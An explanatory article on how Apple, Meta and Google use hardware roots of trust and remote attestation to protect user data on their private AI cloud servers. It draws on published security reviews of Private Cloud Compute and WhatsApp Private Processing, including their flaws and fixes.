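# Hardware roots of trust in Apple's, Meta's and Google's private AI clouds

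## What is a hardware root of trust, and what does it have to prove?

Phones can run small AI models, but many requests need a model too large for a phone, so the phone has to send the user's data to a server. Encryption protects the data in transit but not once it arrives, because the model needs readable text. Apple explained in *Private Cloud Compute* that this rules out the end-to-end encryption used by messaging apps. The user cannot see the server, and outsiders have little means of checking an operator's promise not to keep copies. Apple, Meta and Google all use roughly the same remedy. A chip in the server holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about the software running there. The signature is the only evidence of what the server is, and the phone withholds the data until the server has passed a check based on the signed statement.

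Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. On June 8, 2026, it announced that the service would extend to Google's data centers (Dawson, 2026, *NVIDIA and Apple Partner to Secure Apple Intelligence via Confidential Compute*). There it uses Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Meta first described Private Processing, which summarizes WhatsApp messages and suggests wording, in April 2025. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs (Meta, 2025, *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview*). Google followed with Private AI Compute in November 2025. In that system, AMD processors receive requests, Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, run the models, and Titan is the root of trust for the TPU servers (Google, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the cloud*).

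A hardware root of trust is the part of a chip, with fixed code and a built-in secret key, that everything else relies on and that nothing beneath it can check. Companies use the term loosely. Apple's platform security guide applies it only to the Boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, while Apple's 2024 post applies it to the whole server. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general model of how one machine proves its state to another, uses it for components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. In remote attestation, which starts from such a root, a chip signs a statement about its identity and software, and a distant party checks the statement before sending data.

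### One request, step by step

Suppose Ana asks her phone to summarize two hundred unread messages from a family chat, and the phone sends the request to a server with an AMD processor. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe that processor's attestation in detail in *AMD SEV-SNP*, and they expect readers to find the same structure under other names in Intel's version. Apple's and Google's own chips arrange the same elements differently.

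The chain begins in the factory, where AMD sets fuses inside each processor to a different secret value that no software should be able to read. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, derives a signing key from that value, so each chip has its own key. If the key were stored in an ordinary file, an administrator could copy it to a laptop and sign any statement that Ana's phone might require. The factory's security matters as much as the chip's because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, anyone who compromises the process of installing keys can forge evidence later.

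The first code that runs when the server powers on must be unchangeable, so chip makers build it into the chip as read-only memory. An intruder who could rewrite it could load one program while recording the fingerprint of another, and every later step would rely on the false fingerprint.

That fingerprint is the measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software or configuration on the machine: a short number that comes out differently if even one byte changes. In RFC 9334's worked example, the read-only code measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel before starting that, so no stage gets to write its own record. On an AMD server the software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others, and the Secure Processor measures the virtual machine's starting memory one page at a time:

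new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

Because each digest goes into the next, the final number changes if anyone alters a byte, moves a page or loads the pages in a different order. In a typical setup it covers the firmware, the kernel, the small file system used at start-up and the kernel's command line. It leaves out whatever the virtual machine loads afterwards from disk or over the network. An operator who wants that covered too has to put the check into a stage that the chip did measure. Without any measurement, the signature would prove only that the server contains a real AMD chip, which might be busy copying Ana's messages into a database. (Measuring also differs from blocking. Under secure boot a machine refuses to start code that lacks an approved signature, and Apple's servers do both.)

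Ana's phone now opens a connection and sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses once. Software on the server generates a new pair of encryption keys and asks the Secure Processor for a report. This is a file of about one kilobyte with the measurement, the firmware versions, settings such as whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes that the requesting software can fill. The software fills them with hashes that cover the nonce and the new public key, and the Secure Processor signs the whole report. The nonce prevents the operator from replaying an old report, and including the public key prevents it from passing along a genuine report from a well-behaved machine while Ana's phone encrypts her messages to a key on another machine. However, the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. AMD's chip computed the measurement when the virtual machine started, so it doesn't reflect any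 changes to the software since then.

Ana's phone also has to check whose key made a signature, because anyone can make up a key and sign with it. AMD's root key signs a certificate for a key that covers a processor family, and the family key signs one for each chip's signing key. The phone has to hold a copy of the root key in advance. Asad and colleagues warn that if a phone fetched the key at the moment of checking, an attacker on the network might send it a fake. AMD's certificate shows that the chip is an AMD chip, but it doesn't show who controls it, and a chip in an attacker's basement has a certificate too. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to an office that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, when the manufacturer can vouch for every healthy laptop it has made. An operator can narrow this gap by registering its machines. Apple, for example, issues a certificate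 for each of its own servers.

A chip's attestation also includes its security patch level, which is the version of its firmware and microcode, the processor's own updatable low-level program. AMD calls this the "TCB version" and mixes the version numbers into the derivation of the signing key through a one-way function, so knowing the key for one version does not help anyone compute the key for another. Ana's phone requires a minimum patch level. If it accepted any version, an operator could go back to old firmware with a known vulnerability, where the chip still allows that, and present a report that passes every other check.

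The phone now has a 48-byte number and must decide whether it belongs to software it should accept. If the operator supplied a private list of good numbers, it could also approve a special build for Ana alone. A transparency log prevents this by recording the measurements of approved software in a public, append-only list. Phones accept a build only if it is in the log, so the operator can still approve bad software, but only where outsiders can find it. Apple's phones encrypt only to servers whose measurements match its log. Meta has an outside company, Cloudflare, sign and keep the entries. Google publishes hashes of its server programs, though at the 2025 launch its servers got their credentials by matching reference values internal to Google.

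Only after the last comparison does Ana's phone encrypt her messages to the server's new public key and send them.

### What protects the data on the server

An accurate report would do Ana little good if an administrator could still read her messages from the server's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine, including its administrator, should not be able to read or change. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX create a confidential virtual machine by putting an entire virtual machine inside a TEE and encrypting its memory to keep the host from reading it. NVIDIA Confidential Computing extends this protection to GPUs. These are called commodity TEEs because anyone can buy chips with these features.

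Memory encryption provides much of the protection. Data is readable inside the processor package, but a circuit at the chip's edge encrypts it on its way to the memory modules. The circuit uses a key specific to that virtual machine, and the hypervisor, the program that creates and schedules virtual machines, never has the key. Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from replacing a page of memory with an older copy or swapping it for another page. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and at what address the page belongs, and the processor raises a fault when an access does not match the table.

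The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. These parts are called "trusted" because the user depends on them, whether or not they deserve that trust. For SEV-SNP, they are AMD's processor, its firmware and the software inside the virtual machine. The hypervisor and the rest of the cloud operator's software are excluded. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. When Apple moved into Google's data centers, it included every component there in the trusted computing base, from the firmware through the host's operating system to the application, because it does not want to rely on confidential computing alone.

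### Four kinds of attacker

A remote intruder has only a network connection, and may be an ordinary user who sends a malformed request to try to take over the program that reads it. TEEs give little protection against this. A kernel bug in a confidential virtual machine is as exploitable as the same bug anywhere else. Meta acknowledges that each of its virtual machines serves many people, so one break-in could expose several users' messages.

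Commodity TEEs are mainly meant to defend against an administrator with full software control. This administrator can read and write the host's memory, change which physical memory a virtual machine gets, pause or copy the machine, and control its disk and network devices. A criminal with a stolen administrator password has the same powers, and Apple notes that ransomware gangs routinely target these passwords. No TEE promises availability, so the administrator can always switch the server off. The administrator can also still measure how long the virtual machine's operations take, and AMD says SEV-SNP does not defend against such leaks, known as side channels.

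Someone with physical access to the server can also use a memory interposer (a circuit board placed between a processor and its memory module to observe or alter the traffic), a device that disturbs the chip's voltage, or equipment for opening the chip itself. Memory encryption defeats the simpler method of removing a memory module and reading it elsewhere. Intel and AMD exclude active tampering from their threat models, although Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, put the cost of recent interposer attacks at under $1,000.

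The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of a TEE. Meta, explaining an industry consortium's definition, includes anyone with physical access to the hardware among the people a TEE might have to keep out. AMD's model relies on whoever houses the machine not to tamper with the chip. That is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor, so the user has to trust the company's handling of the hardware while distrusting its software. Apple, by contrast, includes a skilled physical attacker in the threat model for its own servers, and tries to ensure that breaking into one server does not give access to a chosen person's data.

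The chip's designer or key holder is in a stronger position than any of these. That company, or a rogue employee with the right access, could build in a backdoor, sign malicious firmware or certify a key that isn't in any chip, and Ana's phone would not detect it. Meta treats collusion with its hardware vendors as out of scope. AMD and Meta are at least separate companies, whereas on a server with Apple's or Google's own chips, the designer is also the operator.

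### What attestation cannot show

A valid report does not prove that the chip is free of flaws. On the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, code-named Milan, researchers combined a flaw in the boot firmware with missing write protection on the fuses to extract the secret behind the signing keys, using software alone. With that secret, they could forge reports at any patch level, as Asad and colleagues recount. AMD patched the entry point, but requiring a minimum patch level does not stop someone who already has a chip's secret, because they can sign whatever version number the phone requires. Revoking the chip's certificate would work, but only if the compromised chip has been identified.

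Rezabek and colleagues observe that Intel's and AMD's attestation reports cover the processor model, the microcode and the software at launch, but contain no evidence of where the processor is. A machine on a workbench with an interposer attached can produce the same valid report as one in a guarded data center. They propose adding a second signature, from a security chip that the cloud provider has certified, and checking that both signatures come from the same physical machine. They built this on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. The scheme assumes that the data center's owner is a disinterested party with a reputation to lose, which suits a bank that rents servers from Google. It would do much less for a WhatsApp user who hopes to avoid having to trust Meta, because Meta runs Private Processing in its own data centers.

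Attestation also cannot show that the approved software is harmless. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", so software with a backdoor still gets an accurate measurement. Somebody has to examine the software itself, which takes time, and Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. Phones may have relied on a faulty release for weeks before outside researchers can examine it.

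Approved software may also send data out on purpose, and its measurements will still match the log. When an AI model in WhatsApp's Private Processing needs current information, it writes a search query based on the user's prompt. The query leaves the TEE in plain text and goes to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and it keeps the user's identity out of the queries. Users can see the queries afterwards and can turn the feature off.

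## How does Apple root trust in its own silicon?

Ana's Mac can proofread an email by itself, but when she asks for a summary, it sends the text to Private Cloud Compute. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) established this in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* by testing which of Apple's AI features contacted the servers. They also found the same client software on an iPhone. The routing happens in the background, and the device has no setting to keep all processing local, so Ana may be relying on Apple's servers without knowing it.

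The original servers run on Apple's own chips and remain in use alongside the newer ones in Google's data centers. Apple documents the original servers in the *Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, first published in October 2024 and heavily revised since. By August 14, 2026, the guide had a new contents list with chapters on AI agents, video analysis and servers that check one another, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' online documents. ConductAtlas had recorded no newer version as of its last capture on October 21. Apple promised in June to cover the Google Cloud servers in the guide later in the year, but none of the chapter titles mentions them.

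### From the Boot ROM to the operating system

An Apple server chip combines the main processor with the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. Each starts from its own Boot ROM, according to Apple's *Hardware security overview*.

The main processor's Boot ROM checks Apple's signature on the next program before running it. On some chips that program is a small low-level bootloader, and on others it is iBoot, which loads the kernel. Each stage checks the next in the same way. iBoot also sets aside a region of memory for the Secure Enclave. According to Apple, the Secure Enclave's Boot ROM turns on cryptographic protection for that region, copies the Enclave's operating system (sepOS) into it, and only then checks the copy's hash and signature. Because the copying comes first, the main processor can't present one image for checking and then swap in another.

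Apple signs the software separately for each chip, a process it calls personalization. Every processor has a 64-bit number, the ECID, which Apple does not consider secret. A server's signed manifest contains that number and hashes of the firmware the server may load, so the manifest won't work on another server. This slightly complicates the transparency log, because two servers with identical software have different manifests. An appendix to the guide therefore explains how to identify the software release from a manifest, so that a phone can look it up in the log.

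An Apple server runs only software that Apple has signed, so its measurement only has to show that the software is a release in the public log, not another build that Apple signed but didn't publish. An AMD chip measures and runs any virtual machine the operator gives it, so its measurement has to distinguish the approved software from all other software.

### What the Secure Enclave signs

Each Secure Enclave contains a secret called the UID, which its encryption circuits can use but no software can read. Apple certifies each server's keys, which are rooted in that secret, after the server passes checks on its hardware and software. The Secure Enclave also protects the private keys that decrypt users' requests, so nobody can copy those keys to another machine.

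Attestation is easiest to follow on iPhones and Macs that an employer manages, for which Apple's *Attestation process security* gives the steps. The operating system first asks the Secure Enclave for a key that can't leave the hardware. It then requests an attestation of that key, supplying a freshness code and a list of the properties to include. The result contains hardware identifiers, the public half of the key and hashes of the software that the device loaded, including sepOS and the signed manifest. Because the manifest holds the measurements of the other firmware, its hash covers that firmware too. According to Apple, the device computes these hashes during start-up and keeps them in hardware registers. The operating system can therefore request an attestation but can't set the hashes in it.

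A Private Cloud Compute server needs the same ingredients, and it also has to account for every program on the machine and give the phone a way to match them with the log. The evidence travels as an attestation bundle, whose contents and validation have their own appendix in the guide. The phone has to establish four things:

| What the phone has to establish | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| Apple issued a certificate for the server's key | A genuine Apple chip that Apple never enrolled as a server |
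| The Secure Enclave signed the measurements with a key under that certificate | A server that reports one set of programs and runs another |
| The measurements match a release in the transparency log | A signed build that Apple has kept from the public |
| The encryption key belongs to the server that made the statement | A go-between that forwards a genuine statement with its own key |

On the phone, a background program called privatecloudcomputed validates the attestation and sends the request. The phone encrypts Ana's text with a fresh key, then encrypts that key separately to each server whose attestation passed. Load balancers and other equipment between the phone and the servers handle the request but cannot decrypt it.

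The measurements identify compiled programs, which outsiders can't firmly connect to the source code Apple has published for some components. Dittmar and colleagues point out that nobody can rebuild the programs from source and get identical files, and that the files lack the internal names that would make them easier to read. In one experiment, they overwrote with zeros the signature on a long-lived token that every request includes to prove the device may use the service. Apple's published code checks that signature, but the server still answered. A setting may have turned the check off, or the running program may have differed from the source. The attestation was valid either way. The lapse is minor, since a request also needs a second, valid token, but it shows how little one can conclude about the live service from reading the source code.

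### Limits on code and stored data

Apple controls software that loads after launch with trust caches, which are signed lists of the programs that may run. Apple signs some trust caches for all Macs, but it signs those on a Private Cloud Compute server for that server alone. The Secure Enclave loads them, and nobody can add to them while the server is running. The same rule stops programs from generating new machine code as they run, which web browsers do for speed. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists rewards of up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on a server and up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code with privileges of the attacker's choice.

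An attacker who took over an ordinary kernel could ignore such a list. *Modern iOS Security Features* (2025), a study of recent iPhone software, examines two monitors that Apple has separated from the kernel to prevent this. The Secure Page Table Monitor assigns a type to each page of memory, and the kernel has to go through it to change the type or map the page. The Trusted Execution Monitor checks code signatures. The servers run a cut-down version of iOS and get its protections as Apple adds them.

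Restricted Execution Mode, which the Trusted Execution Monitor also enforces, further narrows the list of programs that can run. A server needs some programs during setup that should not run once people's data arrives. In this mode, the monitor uses flags in the trust cache to decide what can run, and it can refuse a program even if Apple signed it. This is a software protection, but it relies on the processor to keep the kernel out of the monitor's memory.

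The hardware also protects stored data in a way that attestation can't. The Secure Enclave makes new random encryption keys for the server's data volume at every restart and never saves them. After a restart, not even Apple can read what the server wrote before it. A running server can still read its own volume, though, so the software has to delete Ana's email after answering her. Dittmar and colleagues observe that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete a request. Apple's inference program deletes a request's data when it finishes, and the server periodically discards and replaces the memory spaces that hold user data, in case any data remains.

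Apple promised in 2024 to retain no user data in any form after returning a response. The revised guide lists a "Multi-Turn Agent" that holds a conversation over one connection and carries limited state from one request to the next. A conversation can hardly work without that state, but the original promise no longer describes every feature.

### The whole machine is trusted

Unlike the AMD chips described in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), Apple's own servers do not separate a protected guest from an untrusted host. The security vendor Edera says Private Cloud Compute is not a form of confidential computing, because the two address different threats.

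Apple defines the trusted computing base as the server's Apple chip and the related software stack. The definition is in the system description that Apple attached to its June 25, 2026 SOC 3 report, a public audit report on its internal controls. The auditor, Ernst & Young, found that Apple's controls over preparing and certifying the servers were effective for the year to April 30, 2026. It gave no opinion on Apple's wider cybersecurity program or its AI services, so the audit does not confirm that the chip and its software are secure.

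Without that division, an attacker who takes over enough of an Apple server's operating system faces no second barrier protecting the user's data. In exchange, Apple can remove tools that a hostile administrator could abuse. Its servers have no remote shell and can't enter the developer mode used for debugging. They also have no general-purpose logging system, and staff see only a fixed set of metrics and log entries that Apple has reviewed in advance.

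Within the server, boundaries between programs help protect user data. A malformed request would do its damage when the server first processes it, so that step runs in a separate memory space. Sandboxes limit what each program can reach, and the chip's pointer authentication makes it harder to hijack a running program by altering the addresses it jumps to. Apple wrote the inference control code in Swift, which prevents many memory errors. The revised guide also describes a dedicated program for decoding images and video, separate from the programs that use the results.

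Apple documents encryption for the Secure Enclave's own region of memory. Users' prompts are in the rest of the memory, which Apple doesn't mention encrypting in its long 2024 launch post about the server's protections. This is weak evidence that the rest is unencrypted, since Apple may have left details out of a launch post. But Apple accepts in the same post that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data while a server is processing it. It addresses this risk with a controlled supply chain and a way of distributing requests across servers.

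### Requests that use several servers

Apple calls this method target diffusion. The request first passes through a relay run by another company, which hides Ana's internet address from Apple. A load balancer then offers her phone a small group of servers without knowing who she is, and the phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can decrypt it. An attacker who has broken into one server can read the requests that arrive there but shouldn't be able to steer Ana's request to it.

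The anonymity is imperfect. Apple issues a long-lived token for each user and device under a blind signature, which lets Apple sign the token without being able to recognize it later. The device uses this token to obtain single-use tokens for individual requests. Dittmar and colleagues found that a stored random value links each single-use token to the long-lived one, so anyone who held all three could tell which requests belonged together. Only the server that processes the request receives all three. An intruder on that server might recognize a returning device, but would not learn its owner's name unless the prompt revealed it.

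Many requests now need more than one server. A large model may run across several, and Apple's newer agents use tools that run on other machines. Ana's phone can't check each server while the work is in progress, so the servers do it for the phone, which the guide calls "transitive trust". If the phone has accepted server A, and A needs help from server B, A validates B's attestation before sending it any of Ana's data. The phone can rely on this check because it has already checked A's software, which includes the code that rejects unapproved servers. The same reasoning applies to each further server in the chain.

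If an intruder controls A, the check on B is worthless, but the intruder can already read what Ana sent to A. A bug in the checking code would be more serious, because every server with that release would make the same mistake. Spreading each request across several servers also weakens target diffusion somewhat. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 servers, a captured server would receive 0.1% of requests if each went to one server at random, but part of 0.5% of them if each passed through five. For some lookups on machines outside the trusted group, Apple uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides which record the server requested.

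### One company in every role

Apple designs the chip, signs its firmware, certifies each server, approves the releases in the log and runs the service. It also writes the software on Ana's phone that checks all this. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early review by a security consultancy, argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

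Even with Apple in every role, attestation and the lack of administrator tools are useful against an outside criminal or a single dishonest employee. Ana already trusts Apple, because her iPhone depends on the same kind of Boot ROM and Secure Enclave and on Apple's updates. But the evidence that her data is protected is much weaker when the threat is Apple itself, or someone who could compel the company to cooperate.

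Apple could approve software that misuses data. To test this risk, Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small imitation of Apple's system. They focused on Apple Reference Image, a feature that sends raw photographs to Private Cloud Compute to prove that they came from a real camera. The researchers wrote two programs that processed 27 photographs. Both programs passed the same attestation and log checks and returned identical files, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, of the kind used to train a neural network. From that data, the researchers almost perfectly reconstructed the 64-by-64-pixel version that the program had analyzed.

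The result follows from the setup, since the researchers entered both programs in the log themselves and used an ordinary software key in place of a Secure Enclave. They don't claim that Apple trains on these photographs. On a real server, the dishonest program would also have to get its data past the restricted logs or lose it at the next restart. Apple would also have to publish the program for anyone to examine, which is a deterrent, though a weaker one when the files are so hard to read.

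A false certificate for a key outside any Secure Enclave would leave less of a trace, because the log would look normal and researchers who examined the published release would find nothing wrong with it. The safeguard is the procedure for issuing certificates, which involves several Apple teams and an outside observer.

Outside researchers can't easily test the hardware either. Apple's research kit runs the server programs unchanged on a Mac, but with an adapted kernel and start-up process and a virtual Secure Enclave. Apple also publishes iBoot and sepOS in readable form, which it had never done for another product. Researchers can use the kit and this code to look for mistakes in the software, but they can't use a virtual Secure Enclave to check whether the physical one keeps its secret. Apple is the only vendor of the roots of trust on its own silicon, whereas for the servers in Google's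 data centers it requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors wherever a compromised component could leak user data.

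## How does Meta root trust in AMD and NVIDIA chips?

WhatsApp's evidence about the servers behind Private Processing comes from AMD and NVIDIA, which make the processors and GPUs but do not run the service. When Ana asks WhatsApp to summarize her family chat, her request first reaches an orchestrator, a program in a confidential virtual machine that coordinates the work. The orchestrator sends the messages to a second virtual machine, the predictor, which has a GPU and runs the language model. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the full report of a review by Trail of Bits, describes a third virtual machine, also with a GPU, that checks the summary against Meta's standards. All three virtual machines depend on AMD's SEV-SNP, and the two with GPUs also depend on NVIDIA Confidential Computing.

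Meta says in its white paper that it uses NVIDIA's H100 GPU, from the Hopper generation. It revised the paper in March 2026 and again on October 20, 2026, and the latest version mentions NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation only as a possible future option. Meta describes the processors only as AMD EPYC server chips with SEV-SNP, so they may include chips from the Milan generation, whose signing secrets researchers have extracted. A user could probably find out by exporting WhatsApp's record of their requests, which includes AMD's certificates for the chips' signing keys. Each certificate includes the chip's product generation, according to *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), a review of the service by the security firm NCC Group.

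### Inside the AMD processor

The AMD Secure Processor is a small ARM core with its own operating system, and it starts before the main cores. It runs fixed code from read-only memory, fetches its firmware from a separate flash chip and checks AMD's signature on it. It can also load microcode updates at this stage. The version numbers of these components form the security patch level, which AMD combines with the chip's secret to derive the signing key.

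Bakos Lang and colleagues report that AMD also keeps a copy of every chip's secret, because its online service has to compute the matching key before it can issue a certificate. Someone who broke into AMD's records, or had help from inside the company, could obtain a signing key without touching a server. The certificates last seven years, and AMD has no way to revoke a single chip's certificate. Its revocation lists cover only the intermediate keys that sign those certificates.

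The Secure Processor also creates the key that encrypts each virtual machine's memory, and sends it to the memory controllers over a protected channel inside the chip. The encryption depends on the physical address, so a block of encrypted data will not decrypt correctly if the host moves it. Each launch of a virtual machine gets a new key, so a restart should make any saved copies of the encrypted memory useless.

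AMD's Reverse Map Table, which stops the hypervisor from swapping or moving pages, is stored in ordinary memory. The processor keeps the hypervisor away from it, but the table has no cryptographic protection. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out a mismatch: the table is secure only if nobody can reach the memory chips directly, but memory is encrypted in case somebody can. Together, encryption and the table protect against an attacker who reads what remains in memory after a forced restart. They are much weaker against someone who alters the memory of a running server, as a memory interposer can.

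### From the launch measurement to the report

The launch measurement extends only as far as the small file system used at start-up, so Meta stores the expected hash of the main file system there. The small file system checks the main one against this hash before start-up continues. A package loader in the main file system brings in the application and the AI model from the host. It accepts a package only if the package's hash matches the expected one and Cloudflare has signed that hash as an entry in the transparency log.

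AMD's chip doesn't measure those later packages, so Meta includes them in the signed report indirectly. For each connection, a program called the attestation agent collects the proofs for everything the machine has loaded, along with AMD's certificates and the phone's nonce. It hashes this bundle and puts the hash in the report's free field, next to a hash of the connection's public key. The Secure Processor then signs the report, and the agent sends it to the phone inside the certificate for the encrypted connection.

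AMD's signature therefore covers the list of packages, but it does not show that the list is accurate. The phone depends on Meta's agent for an accurate list, and the launch measurement does cover the agent. Meta runs the application in a container, a partly isolated environment within the virtual machine. When Meta was still planning this arrangement, Hess and colleagues warned that an intruder who broke out of the container and took over the rest of the virtual machine could produce reports with false measurements for the application.

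### Adding the GPU

The model processes Ana's messages on the GPU, and the connection from the processor to the GPU runs through hardware that the host controls. Before sending the messages, the virtual machine has to verify that a genuine NVIDIA GPU in the right mode is at the other end.

Each H100 has its own identity key and attestation key, and an identity certificate that traces back to NVIDIA. When the GPU starts, a root of trust on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on all firmware and microcode before running it. The GPU also measures its software and configuration. The virtual machine then checks the GPU during its own start-up:

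1. Meta has already fetched NVIDIA's reference measurements for the firmware and drivers it uses, and the host passes them to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine obtains a signed report from the GPU, validates it and compares the measurements with the reference values.
3. It also checks the versions of the GPU's start-up firmware and of the switch that connects GPUs. The checking code contains a fixed list of the versions Meta has deployed.
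4. If anything fails, the virtual machine shuts down before it can receive a request.

The GPU check is meant to guard against the host, among other parties, but a host that could invent reference values could make a bad GPU pass. Hess and colleagues recommended building the reference values and NVIDIA's root certificate into the orchestrator's software.

After the check, NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU using SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating hardware components. The host cannot read the data on this channel or alter it without being detected. In confidential mode, the GPU shuts off debugging connections and the performance counters that could leak information about the work.

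Once data reaches the H100, it is unencrypted in the GPU's memory. Meta relies on that memory being in the same package as the GPU and running at a speed that makes it hard to tap. NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, is also unencrypted on Hopper hardware, and here Meta relies on the link's speed and on nobody selling equipment that can read it. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered an attack on NVLink improbable, partly because each model they reviewed fitted on one GPU, but Meta now says that some uses need several GPUs. In both cases, protection depends on an attack being difficult and expensive, which could change as equipment improves.

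Meta added the GPU check fairly recently. When Hess and colleagues examined the system in February 2025, the virtual machines switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never checked its attestation report. A dishonest insider could have installed a device that imitated a protected GPU and copied the data before passing it to a real one. Meta fixed this high-severity flaw, but the reviewers recommended a separate review of GPU attestation once Meta finished building it.

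### What WhatsApp checks

Ana's phone does not check NVIDIA's report itself. It checks the orchestrator, and the software on the servers carries out the remaining checks:

| Who checks | What they check | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's phone | The orchestrator's AMD report | The signature traces back to AMD's root key, the patch level and settings are acceptable, and Cloudflare has signed the software's measurements |
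| The orchestrator | The predictor's AMD report | The same conditions, using its own minimum patch level or the phone's, whichever is higher |
| The predictor | The GPU's NVIDIA report | The GPU is genuine, and its measurements and firmware versions match the approved ones |

Apple's servers use the same reasoning when they pass requests to one another. Ana's phone has identified the orchestrator's software. That software connects only to approved predictors, and an approved predictor will not start with a GPU that fails its check. A mistake in the GPU check would therefore expose Ana's messages even if everything her phone checked was in order. Responsibility for the GPU check has moved from the orchestrator, which verified the GPU reports in the design that Hess and colleagues describe.

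The WhatsApp app comes with AMD's root key, the revocation lists for AMD's intermediate keys, the minimum patch levels, the permitted settings and Cloudflare's public key. An attacker on the network cannot replace any of these, but Meta has to update the app to change them. Bakos Lang and colleagues say a change can take up to three months to reach users' phones. If AMD fixed a serious flaw, some phones might keep accepting the old patch level for weeks.

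The permitted settings include bans on debugging and on moving the virtual machine to another host. Hess and colleagues wanted the phone to require several more settings, including one that stops the host from reading even encrypted memory, since patterns in encrypted data can reveal information. Meta answered that its current kernel did not support most of them and that it was working with its vendors to add support.

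The phone depends on Cloudflare's signature for the software measurements. Meta acknowledges that Cloudflare's log is a simple list, without the Merkle tree that many transparency logs use, a structure of linked hashes that reveals later changes to old entries. Hess and colleagues concluded that the log depends critically on Cloudflare's honesty, because Cloudflare could show a newcomer a different version of a past entry than it showed earlier observers. Meta says future versions will allow cryptographic verification without relying on a particular outside company.

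### Flaws behind a valid signature

Trail of Bits' April 2026 summary, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Several of the serious issues were in the attestation process. Each of these could have led the phone to accept an unsafe server based on a genuine signature, without anyone breaking AMD's cryptography.

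The first version of the system treated a valid report as proof that the phone was talking to a protected machine at that moment, even though the report contained nothing from the phone. The server could therefore present the same report to any number of users. An attacker who extracted the connection's private key from one virtual machine could have copied the key and the report to an ordinary computer and posed as Meta's server from then on. Physical attacks on a TEE are often slow and unreliable, so an attack that has to succeed only once is much easier than one that has to succeed for every conversation. Meta now puts a random number from the phone's opening message into every report.

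Another mistake was relying on the patch level in the report. The phone rejected levels that were too old, but the firmware writes that part of the report, so an attacker who had compromised the firmware through an old vulnerability could make it write a current level. AMD's certificate contains a more reliable patch level, because AMD issues each certificate for a key specific to one chip at one patch level, and old firmware cannot derive the key for a newer level. The phone used the certificate to check the report's signature but never compared the two patch levels. It now requires them to match.

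The remaining two flaws came from information that the host supplied and the chip did not measure. One involved a configuration file with details such as network addresses, which the virtual machine read after the launch measurement. Nothing checked the file's contents, so an insider could have added a setting that made the machine load unapproved code as it started. That code could then have copied every message while the attestation stayed valid. Meta could not easily measure the file because it describes internal infrastructure that changes often, so the virtual machine now accepts only a fixed list of settings, limits each value to 50 characters and rejects characters that could have a special meaning to other programs.

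The other was a set of tables, called ACPI tables, that list a machine's devices for the operating system. They can also contain small programs that the operating system runs when it sets up a device. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device whose program read or changed the virtual machine's memory. Encryption would not have stopped this, because the virtual machine's own kernel would have been running the program. Meta now uses a custom bootloader, modified from one in Google's Oak project, that checks the tables during the measured start-up, so tampering changes the measurement. AMD had instead recommended a virtual security chip running at a higher privilege level than the operating system.

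NCC Group also found the problems with patch levels and the configuration file, but rated both low. It described the file mainly as a way to change network addresses undetected, whereas Trail of Bits had worked out how to run code with it. Phones also accepted Cloudflare's signature on a software release however old it was, so an operator could have kept using a release with known vulnerabilities. NCC Group rated this flaw medium, its highest rating in the review, while Trail of Bits called it informational.

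Meta fixed this last flaw by giving releases expiry dates, with the virtual machine's base software expiring within weeks. Enforcing these dates requires an accurate clock, but the host normally sets a virtual machine's clock. Meta's virtual machines therefore get an authenticated time from the network when they start, then count forward with an SEV-SNP timer that the hypervisor cannot change. The phone also sends its own time with each request.

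Trail of Bits reports that before launch Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly addressed four, and left eight unresolved, all of low or informational severity. Two of the partly addressed issues were high-severity. One is that outsiders cannot rebuild the virtual machine's software from source and confirm that the files match. The other concerns which AMD chips the phone will accept.

### Any AMD chip, or only Meta's?

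At the time of the reviews, WhatsApp accepted a report from any genuine AMD processor with an acceptable patch level and approved software. Signing keys extracted from some AMD processors are available online, as Hess and colleagues note, and AMD was still issuing certificates for them. The locks and cameras in Meta's data centers would not stop an attacker who used a key from a chip that was never there.

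Such an attacker would still have to get hold of Ana's traffic. Her phone adds another layer of encryption that only Meta's gateway can remove, so Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that the attack would also require breaking into part of Meta's infrastructure. That would be a real obstacle for an outsider, but much less of one for a dishonest Meta engineer with access to the internal network, whom Private Processing is also supposed to keep out.

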